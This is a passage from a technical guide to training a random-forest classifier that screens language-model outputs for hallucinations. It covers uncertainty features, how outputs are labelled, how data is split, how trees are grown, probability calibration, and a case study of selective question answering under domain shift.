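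These scores show that summary features transferred badly to new tasks, but they are weaker evidence about a gate that someone trains and uses on a single task. XGBoost is the closest method to a random forest in the comparison. Both simple classifiers did worse than random guessing in proportion to the classes, which scored 0.507. F1 depends on the threshold, and Shapiro and colleagues applied one threshold to all ten kinds of task, six of which were missing from the training data.

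A forest can still get some information about token order from features that each add one column to the feature table. Pawar and colleagues include the log-probability of the last token, the mean over the last three, the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens, and the drift from the start of the answer to the end.

*HALT* also reports that using one log-probability per token instead of 20 lowered the score only from 0.670 to 0.593, so the chosen token carries much of the signal. The score of a detector trained on log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it received log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, so a new base model usually requires a new gate.

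### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give different ones when asked again. Simple string comparison exaggerates this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups N answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …),

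where q₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two London and one Lyon, SE is 0.80. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0.

The obvious drawback is cost, since ten answers take roughly ten times the computation of one. A less obvious one is that semantic entropy belongs to the question. All ten answers above get the same 0.80, though seven of them are right. CoCoA, a score that Pawar and colleagues also tested, corrects this by multiplying the uncertainty of the particular answer by its average dissimilarity to the others:

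CoCoA = u(y) × average of (1 − similarity of y to each sampled answer).

Here u(y) is the sum or mean of the answer's negative log-probabilities. If two answers have similar probabilities, a "London" that disagrees with eight of ten samples now scores higher than a "Paris" that agrees with seven.

The grouping step needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Pawar and colleagues used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together. They grouped two answers if their similarity exceeded a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset. This rule can easily group two paragraphs that differ in a single number. Von Neumann entropy, a graded version, avoids the cut-off by applying the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to sum to 1. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, the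 eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.20, while grouping at a cut-off of 0.85 gives an entropy of 0. If the answers are numbers or dates, an exact comparison is simpler and probably better than either method.

Answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, includes one about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

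### Thirteen scores on seven datasets

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY published the most useful recent comparison of these families in September 2026. They collected ten answers per question (20 for the cheques) at temperature 1.0 from three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were hallucinations. The comparison covers 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, because Llama can't read cheque images and all its labelled answers on one other dataset were bad.

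Some of the 13 methods need no training. Besides semantic entropy and CoCoA, these include TopK, which adds two numbers:

TopK = mean token entropy, averaged over the answers + variance between answers of their mean log-probability.

The Gated and Stacked methods need labelled examples. Gated uses semantic entropy if the answers form two or more groups, and otherwise a logistic regression on token features. Stacked compresses the token and semantic features into at most 15 combined variables, then puts those into a single logistic regression. The features would also suit a random forest, though neither method uses one.

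The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. For methods with several versions, it gives the result of the best version on each dataset, which slightly inflates the scores for CoCoA, Gated and Stacked.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance (finance and law questions) | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.714 |
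| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.629 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Long-Text QA (questions on long filings) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
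| Cheque Generation (handwritten amounts) | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

Untrained scores led or tied on six of the seven datasets, but this is limited evidence against trained classifiers. The datasets had at most 200 labelled questions, and Long-Text QA had only 30, so classifiers learned from about 160 examples at most. On every dataset, the confidence interval of the leading method overlapped that of at least one competitor. Trained classifiers did better with the other models, leading on four of seven datasets for GPT-4.1-mini, three of seven for GPT-5.1 and four of five for Llama. Over all 26 combinations, Stacked led or tied in 11, more than any other family, and its best version came within 0.05 of the leader in 20. Choosing a sensible threshold for the untrained scores also requires labelled data.

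The success of TopK on GPT-5.4 is surprising because only one of its two terms contributed. With one candidate per token, the entropy term is always zero, which leaves only the variance of the mean log-probability across ten answers. This variance alone performed best on three datasets, and an operator who can get only the chosen token's log-probability can still compute it.

Gated did worse than chance on two datasets. One likely reason is that it ranks the outputs of its two branches on one scale, although one is an entropy and the other is a probability of error. Nine matching answers and one different answer give an entropy of 0.33, which does not mean a 33% probability of error. It is safer to give a classifier both features and let it learn how to combine them.

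Pawar and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per token and the temperature. With GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised the average Stacked AUROC from 0.634 to 0.741, but on SQuAD it made no difference. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the AUROC on AmbigQA from 0.700 to 0.461 and raised it on HotpotQA from 0.634 to 0.706. The same feature can thus mean something different at another temperature, so the classifier should be trained and used with the same settings.

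### Confidently wrong answers

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a consistent correct answer. Pawar and colleagues found that, among questions with a hallucinated answer, all samples fell into one group in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and 99% on Financial Summaries, with the other datasets in between.

The grouping rule accounts for part of the 99%. GPT-5.4's summaries were so similar overall that the rule put them in one group, and semantic entropy did no better than chance. The graded version, computed from the same summaries, reached 0.750 because it kept the differences that the rule's cut-off removed.

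Token probabilities help with some of the remaining cases. When all the samples agreed, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for good ones on six of the seven datasets, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Adding more features of the same kind won't solve this, because they all come from the model that made the mistake, and catching a confident error takes evidence from outside that model.

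### Comparing the answer with a source

If the base model summarises a document or extracts data from it, the document can supply that evidence. The simplest feature is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source. Suppose an invoice reads "Invoice total EUR 1,450, due 31 March" and the model writes "The invoice total is EUR 1,540". Three of the six words occur in the source, only slightly fewer than the four that would occur with the right amount. Another feature is the number of figures in the answer that are missing from the source, which is one for the wrong answer and zero for the right one. A narrow feature like this, aimed at the error the operator cares about, can be more useful than a general one. This one fails when a correct answer contains a figure that the source doesn't, such as a sum.

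Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, built a detector with 33 features per word and no log-probabilities from the base model:

- Twenty compare strings or describe the word's form and position. They include whether the word, or the two- or three-word phrase it belongs to, occurs in the source, and how many new words have come in a row.
- Seven come from an entailment model, which estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence.
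- Six come from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and measure how surprising each word is.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models of the same period wrote the test answers from source documents, and 5.6% of the words were marked as hallucinated. The best single feature, a drop in entailment, had an AUROC of 0.641, and word overlap alone had 0.597. A logistic regression on all 33 features reached 0.730, and a recurrent network reached 0.840. Itkin attributes the largest part of that gain to the order of the words. Hallucinated words come in runs, so a word is more likely to be hallucinated when its neighbours look suspicious.

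The classifiers performed almost as well with only the 20 string features as with all 33. In a single run, the network scored 0.832 with the string features and 0.845 with the full set, while the logistic regression scored 0.702 and 0.730. The other 13 features require running two more neural networks on every answer, which is a lot of computation for a gain of one to three points. Itkin also warns that the surprise features partly reflect which model wrote the text.

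These AUROCs are for single words, while those of Pawar and colleagues are for whole questions, so the two can't be compared. A gate for whole answers can summarise the word-level values, such as by taking the longest run of new words or the lowest entailment score of any sentence. The detector kept most of its accuracy on text from models outside its training data (0.808 on average). It did much worse on a different dataset, with an AUROC of 0.634, so the type of document seems to matter more than the model.

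### Context

The application often has information that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as the user's role, the type of document, the language or the age of a retrieved page. The code-suggestion gates described earlier relied on this kind of information.

Context features mostly reflect how common bad outputs are in a given setting. If 20% of answers about scanned contracts are bad and 3% of answers about typed ones are, document type is a sensible feature. User role is riskier. If the legal team asks harder questions than the sales team and so gets more bad answers, a forest may learn to rate every answer to the legal team as more likely to be bad, and the gate will then block more of that team's good answers. It helps to compare false positive rates between roles and to check whether a more direct measure of difficulty could replace role.

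### What the providers return

Many of these features depend on log-probabilities, which have become harder to get from the newest commercial models. OpenAI's API reference still lists an option to include them with the answer, but whether it works depends on the model and the settings. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer reports receiving 20 candidates per token from the older GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports getting up to five from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's log-probability, and asking for two or more candidates caused a server error. Another developer later received 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

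Reasoning can also make log-probabilities unavailable. OpenAI's error message for some GPT-5 models states that reasoning models do not support them, though developers have obtained them from later models by setting the reasoning effort to "none". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. EvoLink, an API vendor, lists log-probabilities as rejected on GPT-6 Astra. Where the setting works, an operator should check how turning reasoning off affects the answers, since a better filter may not make up for worse answers.

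According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's interface for calling Claude models from software written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The interface returns one answer per request, so computing semantic entropy over ten answers takes ten requests. Models from Claude 4.7 on also reject any temperature below 1. Public reports about Google's models are older and conflict. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the *Do Stop Me Now* experiments obtained 20 candidates from the same model. A short test on the exact model and interface is more reliable than any list of supported features.

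Missing values can corrupt features without causing an error. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that the API returned log-probabilities normally until they turned on structured outputs, which force the answer into a fixed format. The API then returned an empty list. If the gate's code converts an empty list to a mean of 0, the forest receives the value for a perfectly certain answer, because a log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1. The code should record the value as missing and add a feature that indicates this.

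An operator who can't get the base model's log-probabilities can use those of a second, open model. Shapiro and colleagues did this for their main results, scoring answers from many sources with Llama 3.1 8B. The log-probabilities then measure how likely the text is under the open model, which may encode less knowledge than the base model. In Itkin's test, TinyLlama's log-probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.549 on their own. Without a second model, the operator can still use length, format, source overlap, context and, if the budget allows, repeated answers.

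### Features that arrive too late

Stored logs include events that happened after the gate would have had to decide on an answer, such as the user editing it or opening a complaint. These events predict bad outputs very well, but they haven't happened yet when the gate runs, so a forest trained on them can perform excellently in testing and then fail in use.

Label leakage is harder to spot in features that average over time. Suppose one feature is the share of a user's answers that turned out to be bad, computed over the whole log. This share includes the label of the answer being classified, which accounts for all of it when the user has one answer and a fifth of it when the user has five. The feature should count only earlier answers whose outcome was already known at the time of the prediction.

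The gate's position also limits which features it can use. A gate that can stop an answer halfway has only values computed from the text so far, so its training data should include such values too. Semantic entropy can't be computed until the slowest of the repeated answers finishes, which may take too long for a chat window but be acceptable for an overnight batch of invoices. The simplest safeguard is to have the live system compute and store every feature when the gate makes its decision, even before the gate is allowed to act, and to train only on those stored values. The training data then contains only values that the live gate would have had.

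## Labelling outputs and training the random forest

A random forest learns from examples, so the operator first has to collect outputs from the base model and label each one good or bad. The forest will reproduce the judgements in these labels, including the mistaken ones.

### Defining a bad output

The definition should be a written rule that two people can apply separately with mostly the same results. *CrossHallu* (2026), which tests hallucination detectors in English and Arabic, counts an answer as a hallucination if it is factually incorrect, fabricated or unsupported by the question or reference. Expressing uncertainty doesn't count. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts refusals to answer as hallucinations. Either choice can be sensible, depending on the application. A refusal is useless to a program that fills in invoice fields, but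 it may be the best available answer to a question about a drug dose.

It helps to record more detail than the forest needs. *CHORD* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, then reduces these categories to two classes. An operator who stores such categories, or finer ones such as "wrong amount" and "missing field", can change the definition of the two classes later without labelling everything again.

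The outputs should come from the system that the gate will filter, with the same prompts and settings. If only 2% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 bad ones to learn from. The operator can add suspicious-looking outputs to the training data, but the data for setting the threshold and for testing should stay a random sample. Otherwise the precision and released error rate will be measured on a mix of outputs that never occurs in use.

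### Four sources of labels

| Source | Suits | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | short answers and extracted fields | a right answer in other words counts as bad |
| Experts | specialised or high-stakes material | high cost, and experts also miss errors |
| Users | products already in service | few people respond, and they rate more than correctness |
| Model judges | large volumes | mistakes lean in one direction |

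Labelling an output against a **reference answer** requires a rule for comparing the two texts. Exact match accepts only the reference wording, perhaps after removing punctuation. ROUGE-L is looser: it finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines that sequence's share of each text into an F1 score. *The Illusion of Progress* follows earlier work in labelling an answer bad if the score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one of the answer's six words and the reference's only word. The F1 score is 0.29, so a correct answer is labelled bad. If the reference is "12 March 1848" and the model writes "12 March 1849", the score is 0.67, so a wrong date is labelled good.

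*The Illusion of Progress* compared labels from ROUGE-L and a model judge with those of three human annotators on 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But the annotators agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. The answers were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so neither precision figure describes an ordinary sample.

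This fault is dangerous for a gate that uses length as a feature. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether they were right or wrong, so a forest trained on these labels would learn to detect long answers and would appear to do well. The labels can also make token probabilities look more useful than they are. On one question set, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability, was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. Length was still somewhat predictive under the judge's labels, with an average AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral across three question sets. For amounts and dates, the operator can avoid most of the problem by converting both values to a standard format before comparing them.

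**Experts** can judge answers that have no single correct wording. Their agreement with each other gives an idea of how clear the definition is, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Two people who each mark a random 10% of outputs as bad will agree on 82% of outputs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, κ is 0. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that process images, three experts labelled 200 examples, and their agreement was 0.89 on a version of κ for several labellers.

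Careful human labels can still be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared the published labels of two sets of summaries with verdicts from a GPT model and a Gemini model, and human adjudicators settled the conflicts. The adjudicators decided that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of conflicts on one set and 73% on the other. The original labellers had probably missed some errors, although people settling a dispute may also look harder for faults.

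**Users** supply labels for free, but not many. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied the clinical filter mentioned earlier, which predicts whether hospital staff will reject an answer. Staff rated only 1,196 of 74,729 exchanges (1.6%) with a thumbs up or down, and 878 remained after cleaning. Residents, who are junior doctors, used the system heavily but rated answers much less often than nurses, so a gate trained on these labels may reflect nurses' preferences more than residents'. Staff rejected about 39% of the rated answers in the test period, but the rejection rate among unrated answers is unknown. A thumbs down may also mean that a correct answer was too long or in the wrong style, which makes it a fair label for predicting dissatisfaction but a poor one for catching false statements.

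**Model judges** are language models that label answers from written instructions. They are the only practical way to get tens of thousands of labels, and they often agree with people. In *HALP*, GPT-4 matched the experts' consensus in 97% of cases. Giving the judge more than the question and answer helps. *CHORD*, for example, also gives it acceptable answers and, where available, a list of tempting wrong ones.

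A judge model can agree closely with human labels and still make mostly one kind of mistake. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared labels from GPT-5 mini with human labels for 1,853 answers and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers, but it marked 83 of 980 right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Because about half of the answers were wrong, only 9% of those it marked wrong were actually right. If only 100 of 1,000 outputs were bad, a judge with the same error rates would mark nearly all 100 as bad, along with 76 good ones, so 43% of the outputs it marked bad would be good.

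Because the judge's mistakes are so lopsided, people can correct nearly all of them by rechecking only the 176 outputs it marked as bad. They should also check a random sample of the rest, since the pattern of mistakes may differ with another judge or task. To check GPT-4o's labels in *CrossHallu*, people labelled 180 answers sampled across all its datasets and models. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 95.0%), with a kappa of 0.82. That kappa implies that good and bad labels were about equally common. With 10% bad outputs, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.5.

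Random forests tolerate some random mistakes in labels, which partly cancel out when a tree averages over many examples. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the method in its standard form, tested this by changing 5% of the training labels at random in nine small datasets. The forest's error rate rose by at most 7.9% of its original value, while the error rate of AdaBoost, which gives extra weight to examples it has misclassified, rose by up to 48.9%. This tolerance doesn't extend to systematic faults such as ROUGE-L's bias against long answers, which a forest can learn as if they were a real signal.

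### Splitting the data

The labelled outputs go into four sets. The training set is for growing the trees, the tuning set for choosing features and settings, and the calibration set for choosing the threshold. The test set is for estimating the finished gate's performance, and it should play no part in any earlier choice. With 2,000 labelled outputs, 10% of them bad, a reasonable split might be:

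| Set | Outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tuning | 300 | 30 |
| Calibration | 300 | 30 |
| Test | 400 | 40 |

The last column matters most. If the gate catches 32 of the 40 bad test outputs, its recall is 80%, but the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

A purely random split can put near-copies in both the training set and the test set. If the base model answered one prompt ten times, eight of the answers may land in the training set and two in the test set, and the forest can then classify those two correctly by relying on features specific to that prompt. All answers to one prompt should go into the same set, as should all answers about one document.

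Splitting by time gives a more realistic test, because a gate always filters outputs newer than its training data. Unell and colleagues trained on the first eight weeks (283 rated queries), tuned on the next four (162) and tested on the following 19 weeks. After testing on each week's data, they added it to the training set. They also dropped repeats of a question by the same user within an hour.

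### How one tree divides the outputs

A decision tree sorts outputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an answer has more than 40 tokens. The training procedure picks the test that separates good from bad outputs most cleanly. A common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two outputs drawn at random with replacement have different labels:

Gini = 1 − (share bad)² − (share good)².

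Take ten outputs, four of them bad. Their impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Suppose a test on the least likely token puts six outputs on one side, one of them bad, and four on the other, three of them bad. The calculation is then:

| Group | Bad | Good | Gini impurity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 0.278 | 6/10 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 4/10 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.32 | |

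The split lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.32. A split that separated a single bad output from the other nine would lower it only to 0.40, so the procedure would use the first split. It tries every feature and every useful cut-off, keeps the best split, and repeats the search within each group. Only the order of a feature's values matters, so using a probability or its logarithm gives practically the same result.

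A group that the tree doesn't split further is called a leaf. The tree's score for a new output is the fraction of training outputs in its leaf that are bad. If the tree stopped here, a new output in the first group would score 1/6, or about 0.17, and one in the second would score 0.75.

If the splitting continues, every leaf eventually contains only good or only bad outputs, and the tree has memorised its training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, measure how this affects accuracy. They used answers from RedPajama-INCITE-7B, an open model whose training text is public. Their features were the average log-probabilities of the prompt and the answer, and counts of how often pieces of each occur in the model's training text. They labelled an answer bad if it didn't exactly match a reference. They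 sampled equal numbers of good and bad answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between its top and a leaf.

| Depth | TriviaQA, training | TriviaQA, test | CoQA, training | CoQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| 7 | 84.3% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 73.4% | 99.1% | 64.9% |

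At depth 20, the trees were almost perfect on their training data but clearly worse on new answers. On a third dataset, NQ-Open, test accuracy was the same at depth 3 and depth 20 (72.7%), but it varied so much between runs that a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

Even shallow trees are unstable. Zhang and colleagues resampled the NQ-Open training data 200 times and grew a tree of depth 3 each time. All 200 trees agreed on 6% of the test questions when they used the full set of features, and on none when they used only the answer's log-probability.

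### From one tree to a forest

A random forest makes use of this instability by averaging many trees that differ from one another:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking n outputs at random from the n training outputs and allowing repeats.
2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each split, consider only a small random subset of the features.
3. Repeat with new samples until there are, say, 500 trees.
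4. Give a new output to every tree and average the scores.

The random subsets of features keep the trees from becoming too similar. Without them, if the answer's log-probability is the strongest feature, nearly every tree would split on it first, and averaging nearly identical trees is little better than using one. A common choice is to consider the square root of the number of features at each split, which is three when there are nine features.

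Breiman expressed the trade-off as an upper limit on the forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s².

Here s, the strength, is the average share of trees that vote for the right class minus the share that vote for the wrong one, and ρ measures how strongly the trees' mistakes are correlated. If 80% of the trees are right on average, s is 0.6. The limit is then 53% when ρ is 0.3 and 18% when ρ is 0.1. Breiman expected the real error to be well below the limit, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what to aim for than as a prediction of performance. In tests on sonar data with 60 features, considering more than about four features per split made the trees more alike but no stronger.

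The forest had a lower error rate than its individual trees on all 19 datasets in Breiman's main comparison. On the diabetes data, the error rate was 24.2% for the forest and 33.1% for a single tree. The random feature subsets made these trees weaker than ordinary ones, so the gain over a carefully grown single tree would be smaller.

The forest's score for an output with features v is

g(v) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T,

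where T is the number of trees and p₁ is the share of bad outputs in the leaf that v reaches in the first tree. If five trees give 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, the score is 0.65. (Breiman's original version counts each tree's vote for good or bad instead.) Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, list the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library: 100 trees, no limit on depth and leaves as small as one example. With these settings nearly every leaf is pure, so a score of 0.62 means that about 62 of the 100 trees ended in a bad leaf.

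Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training outputs, because the chance that n draws all miss a given output is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 0.37 as n grows. The outputs a tree didn't train on are "out of bag" for that tree. Scoring each training output with only those trees for which it is out of bag gives an estimate of performance on new data without a separate test set. The estimate is slightly pessimistic with a small forest, since only about a third of the trees score each output. It can also be much too optimistic when the data contain near-copies, because a tree that left out one answer to a prompt may have trained on nine others. In that case the operator should rely on the separate sets, or draw the bootstrap samples by whole prompt instead of by single answer.

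### Class weights, depth and number of trees

When bad outputs are rare, a tree can reach low impurity without separating them well from the good ones. Class weights make each bad output count for more. The usual "balanced" setting gives both classes the same total weight. With 100 bad and 900 good outputs, each bad output gets a weight of 5 and each good output about 0.56.

These weights distort the scores. A leaf with one bad output and nine good ones should give a score of 0.1, but balanced weights give 0.5. Training on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did, has the same effect. If 10% of real outputs are bad, the operator can undo the distortion by dividing the odds of each score g, g/(1 − g), by 9. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/9, or a score of 0.1. The correction is only approximate for a forest with very deep trees, whose leaves are pure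 whatever the weights. Lowering the threshold is often a simpler way to catch more bad outputs than weighting.

Adding trees doesn't cause overfitting. Breiman proved that the error rate settles at a limit as the forest grows, so the only drawback of more trees is the extra computation. Depth, however, affects the quality of the scores. A shallow tree gives the same score to outputs with different risks, while a deep tree bases each score on only a few examples. Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate this with a small artificial dataset. The expected loss, a Brier score summed over both classes, was 0.50 for a tree with no split, 0.38 with one split and 0.75 when every leaf was pure. In a separate simulation with whole forests, a maximum depth of 4 gave better probabilities than 2 or 8.

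The best depth depends on the data, so the operator should compare several depths on the tuning set. Shaker and Hüllermeier searched over depths from 2 to 100 and minimum leaf sizes from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum leaf size is a convenient way to limit tree growth because it stops splitting only where few examples remain.

### Recalibrating the score

To check whether a forest's scores are calibrated, the operator groups held-out outputs by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its outputs that are bad. If outputs with scores around 0.2 are bad only 8% of the time, the scores need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

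One cause is the averaging. scikit-learn's documentation page *Probability calibration* repeats an explanation by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. An output that is certainly good should score 0, but if 8 of 100 trees put it in a bad leaf by chance, it scores 0.08, and no tree can give a negative score to compensate. The same happens in reverse near 1, so extreme scores are rare. However, Shaker and Hüllermeier found that forests with default settings gave scores that were too extreme when the two classes overlapped heavily and there were few features, which could easily be true of a gate.

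**Platt scaling** passes the score g through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·g + B)).

The fitting procedure chooses A and B to make the observed labels as likely as possible. With A = −8 and B = 4, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.08, 0.5 stays at 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.96. To avoid overconfidence on small samples, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) gives these as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for bad outputs and 1/(N₋ + 2) for good ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of bad and good outputs. With 30 bad and 270 good outputs, the targets are 0.969 and 0.004. Because the curve has a fixed shape, it can't leave every score unchanged, so it may slightly worsen the calibration of a forest that was already well calibrated.

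**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It fits a series of rising steps that minimise the squared error. Take six outputs in order of score:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 = bad) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The labels at 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but with so few examples it gives every output that scores 0.6 or more a 100% probability of being bad. The fit also creates ties, so no threshold on the fitted values can separate an output that scored 0.3 from one that scored 0.4.

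Platt scaling is a safer choice than isotonic regression for small samples. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) tested both on boosted trees and found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 examples. According to the scikit-learn page, isotonic regression becomes competitive at about 1,000, but few operators will have that many labels available for calibration.

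Either method needs scores for outputs that the trees didn't train on. A bad training output is in the bootstrap sample of about 63% of the trees, and each of those trees gives it a score of 1 if fully grown, so its forest score is at least about 0.63 however harmless it looks. Since the calibration set is reserved for the threshold, the curve can be fitted to out-of-bag scores or to scores on the tuning set. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an earlier comparison in which out-of-bag scores generally worked better than a separate set.

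Recalibration may not be worth the trouble. On 30 real datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier found no method that consistently improved a forest, and a well-tuned forest often did as well as the best of them. Using 500 trees instead of 100 gave the lowest average Brier score, 0.0848, compared with 0.0898 after Platt scaling. It makes sense to add trees and tune the leaf size first, and to recalibrate only if the grouped check still shows a clear mismatch.

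### A complete example from 2020

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, built a gate that follows most of this procedure. The base model was BERT, an older model that answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. It has one probability for each possible answer, whereas a model that generates text has one for each token, so the numbers below don't predict how a forest would perform on current models. The design is still instructive because it tests domain shift, a difference between the data the gate was trained on and the data it is used on.

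Kamath and colleagues trained the base model on SQuAD. They then trained the random forest on 1,600 other SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, with 400 more of each for tuning. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset not used for training or tuning. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets from a list of five. The forest used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. An answer counted as right if it exactly matched a reference answer.

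The table shows how many questions each method could answer while 80% or 90% of the released answers were right.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the second dataset added to the base model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Forest trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Forest trained on both datasets | 56.1% | 29.4% |
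| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The forest's coverage at 80% accuracy was about eight percentage points higher than the top probability's, but its ranking was still far from perfect. Kamath and colleagues calculated these coverages from the test results, whereas an operator has to set the threshold beforehand and may miss the intended accuracy.

The top probability did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in different datasets. At a value of 0.6, about 80% of the SQuAD answers were right, compared with about 45% of the others. A single threshold therefore released too many answers to unfamiliar questions and too few to familiar ones. Passage length helped the forest correct for this, since it differs greatly between the datasets. Removing passage length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, and removing all the probabilities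 lowered it to 24.6%. Removing the answer's length made little difference (55.7%). Removing only the top probability also made little difference (55.5%), presumably because the other four contain much of the same information. Kamath and colleagues left out question length and word overlap with the passage because they had not helped during tuning.

When all the test questions came from one source, the forest's advantage almost disappeared. The forest mainly helped by making scores comparable across sources, so a gate for a single uniform task may gain little from this design. Training examples helped most on sources similar to their own. Examples from TriviaQA improved results on SearchQA, which also takes its passages from web snippets, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts.

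With the overall accuracy target set at 80%, 89% of the released SQuAD answers were right, but only 60% of those from the unseen dataset were. The forest met the target mainly by releasing more SQuAD answers. Withholding every answer to an unfamiliar question would not have been better, because the base model also answered many of those questions correctly. A forest trained to recognise SQuAD questions instead of right answers reached only 37.9% coverage.

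Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. With NewsQA in training and TriviaQA in the test, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers sampled from the 1,000 most confident mistakes. In 62% of them, the answer was a valid alternative or a slightly different span that should have counted as right. For NewsQA and HotpotQA, the share was 34%. These shares don't apply to errors in general, because faulty labels tend to be more common among the most confident mistakes. An operator who reads the outputs on which the forest and the labels disagree most strongly will therefore find many labelling mistakes with little effort.

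Training the forest on the second dataset worked better than training the base model on it, but the reverse was true when labelled examples from the test domain were available. Kamath and colleagues compared the two approaches by the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better. Retraining the base model on the test-domain examples and using its top probability gave 16.35, while training the forest on them gave 17.87. An operator who has such examples and can retrain the base model should therefore consider doing that first.

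## When a random forest is the right classifier

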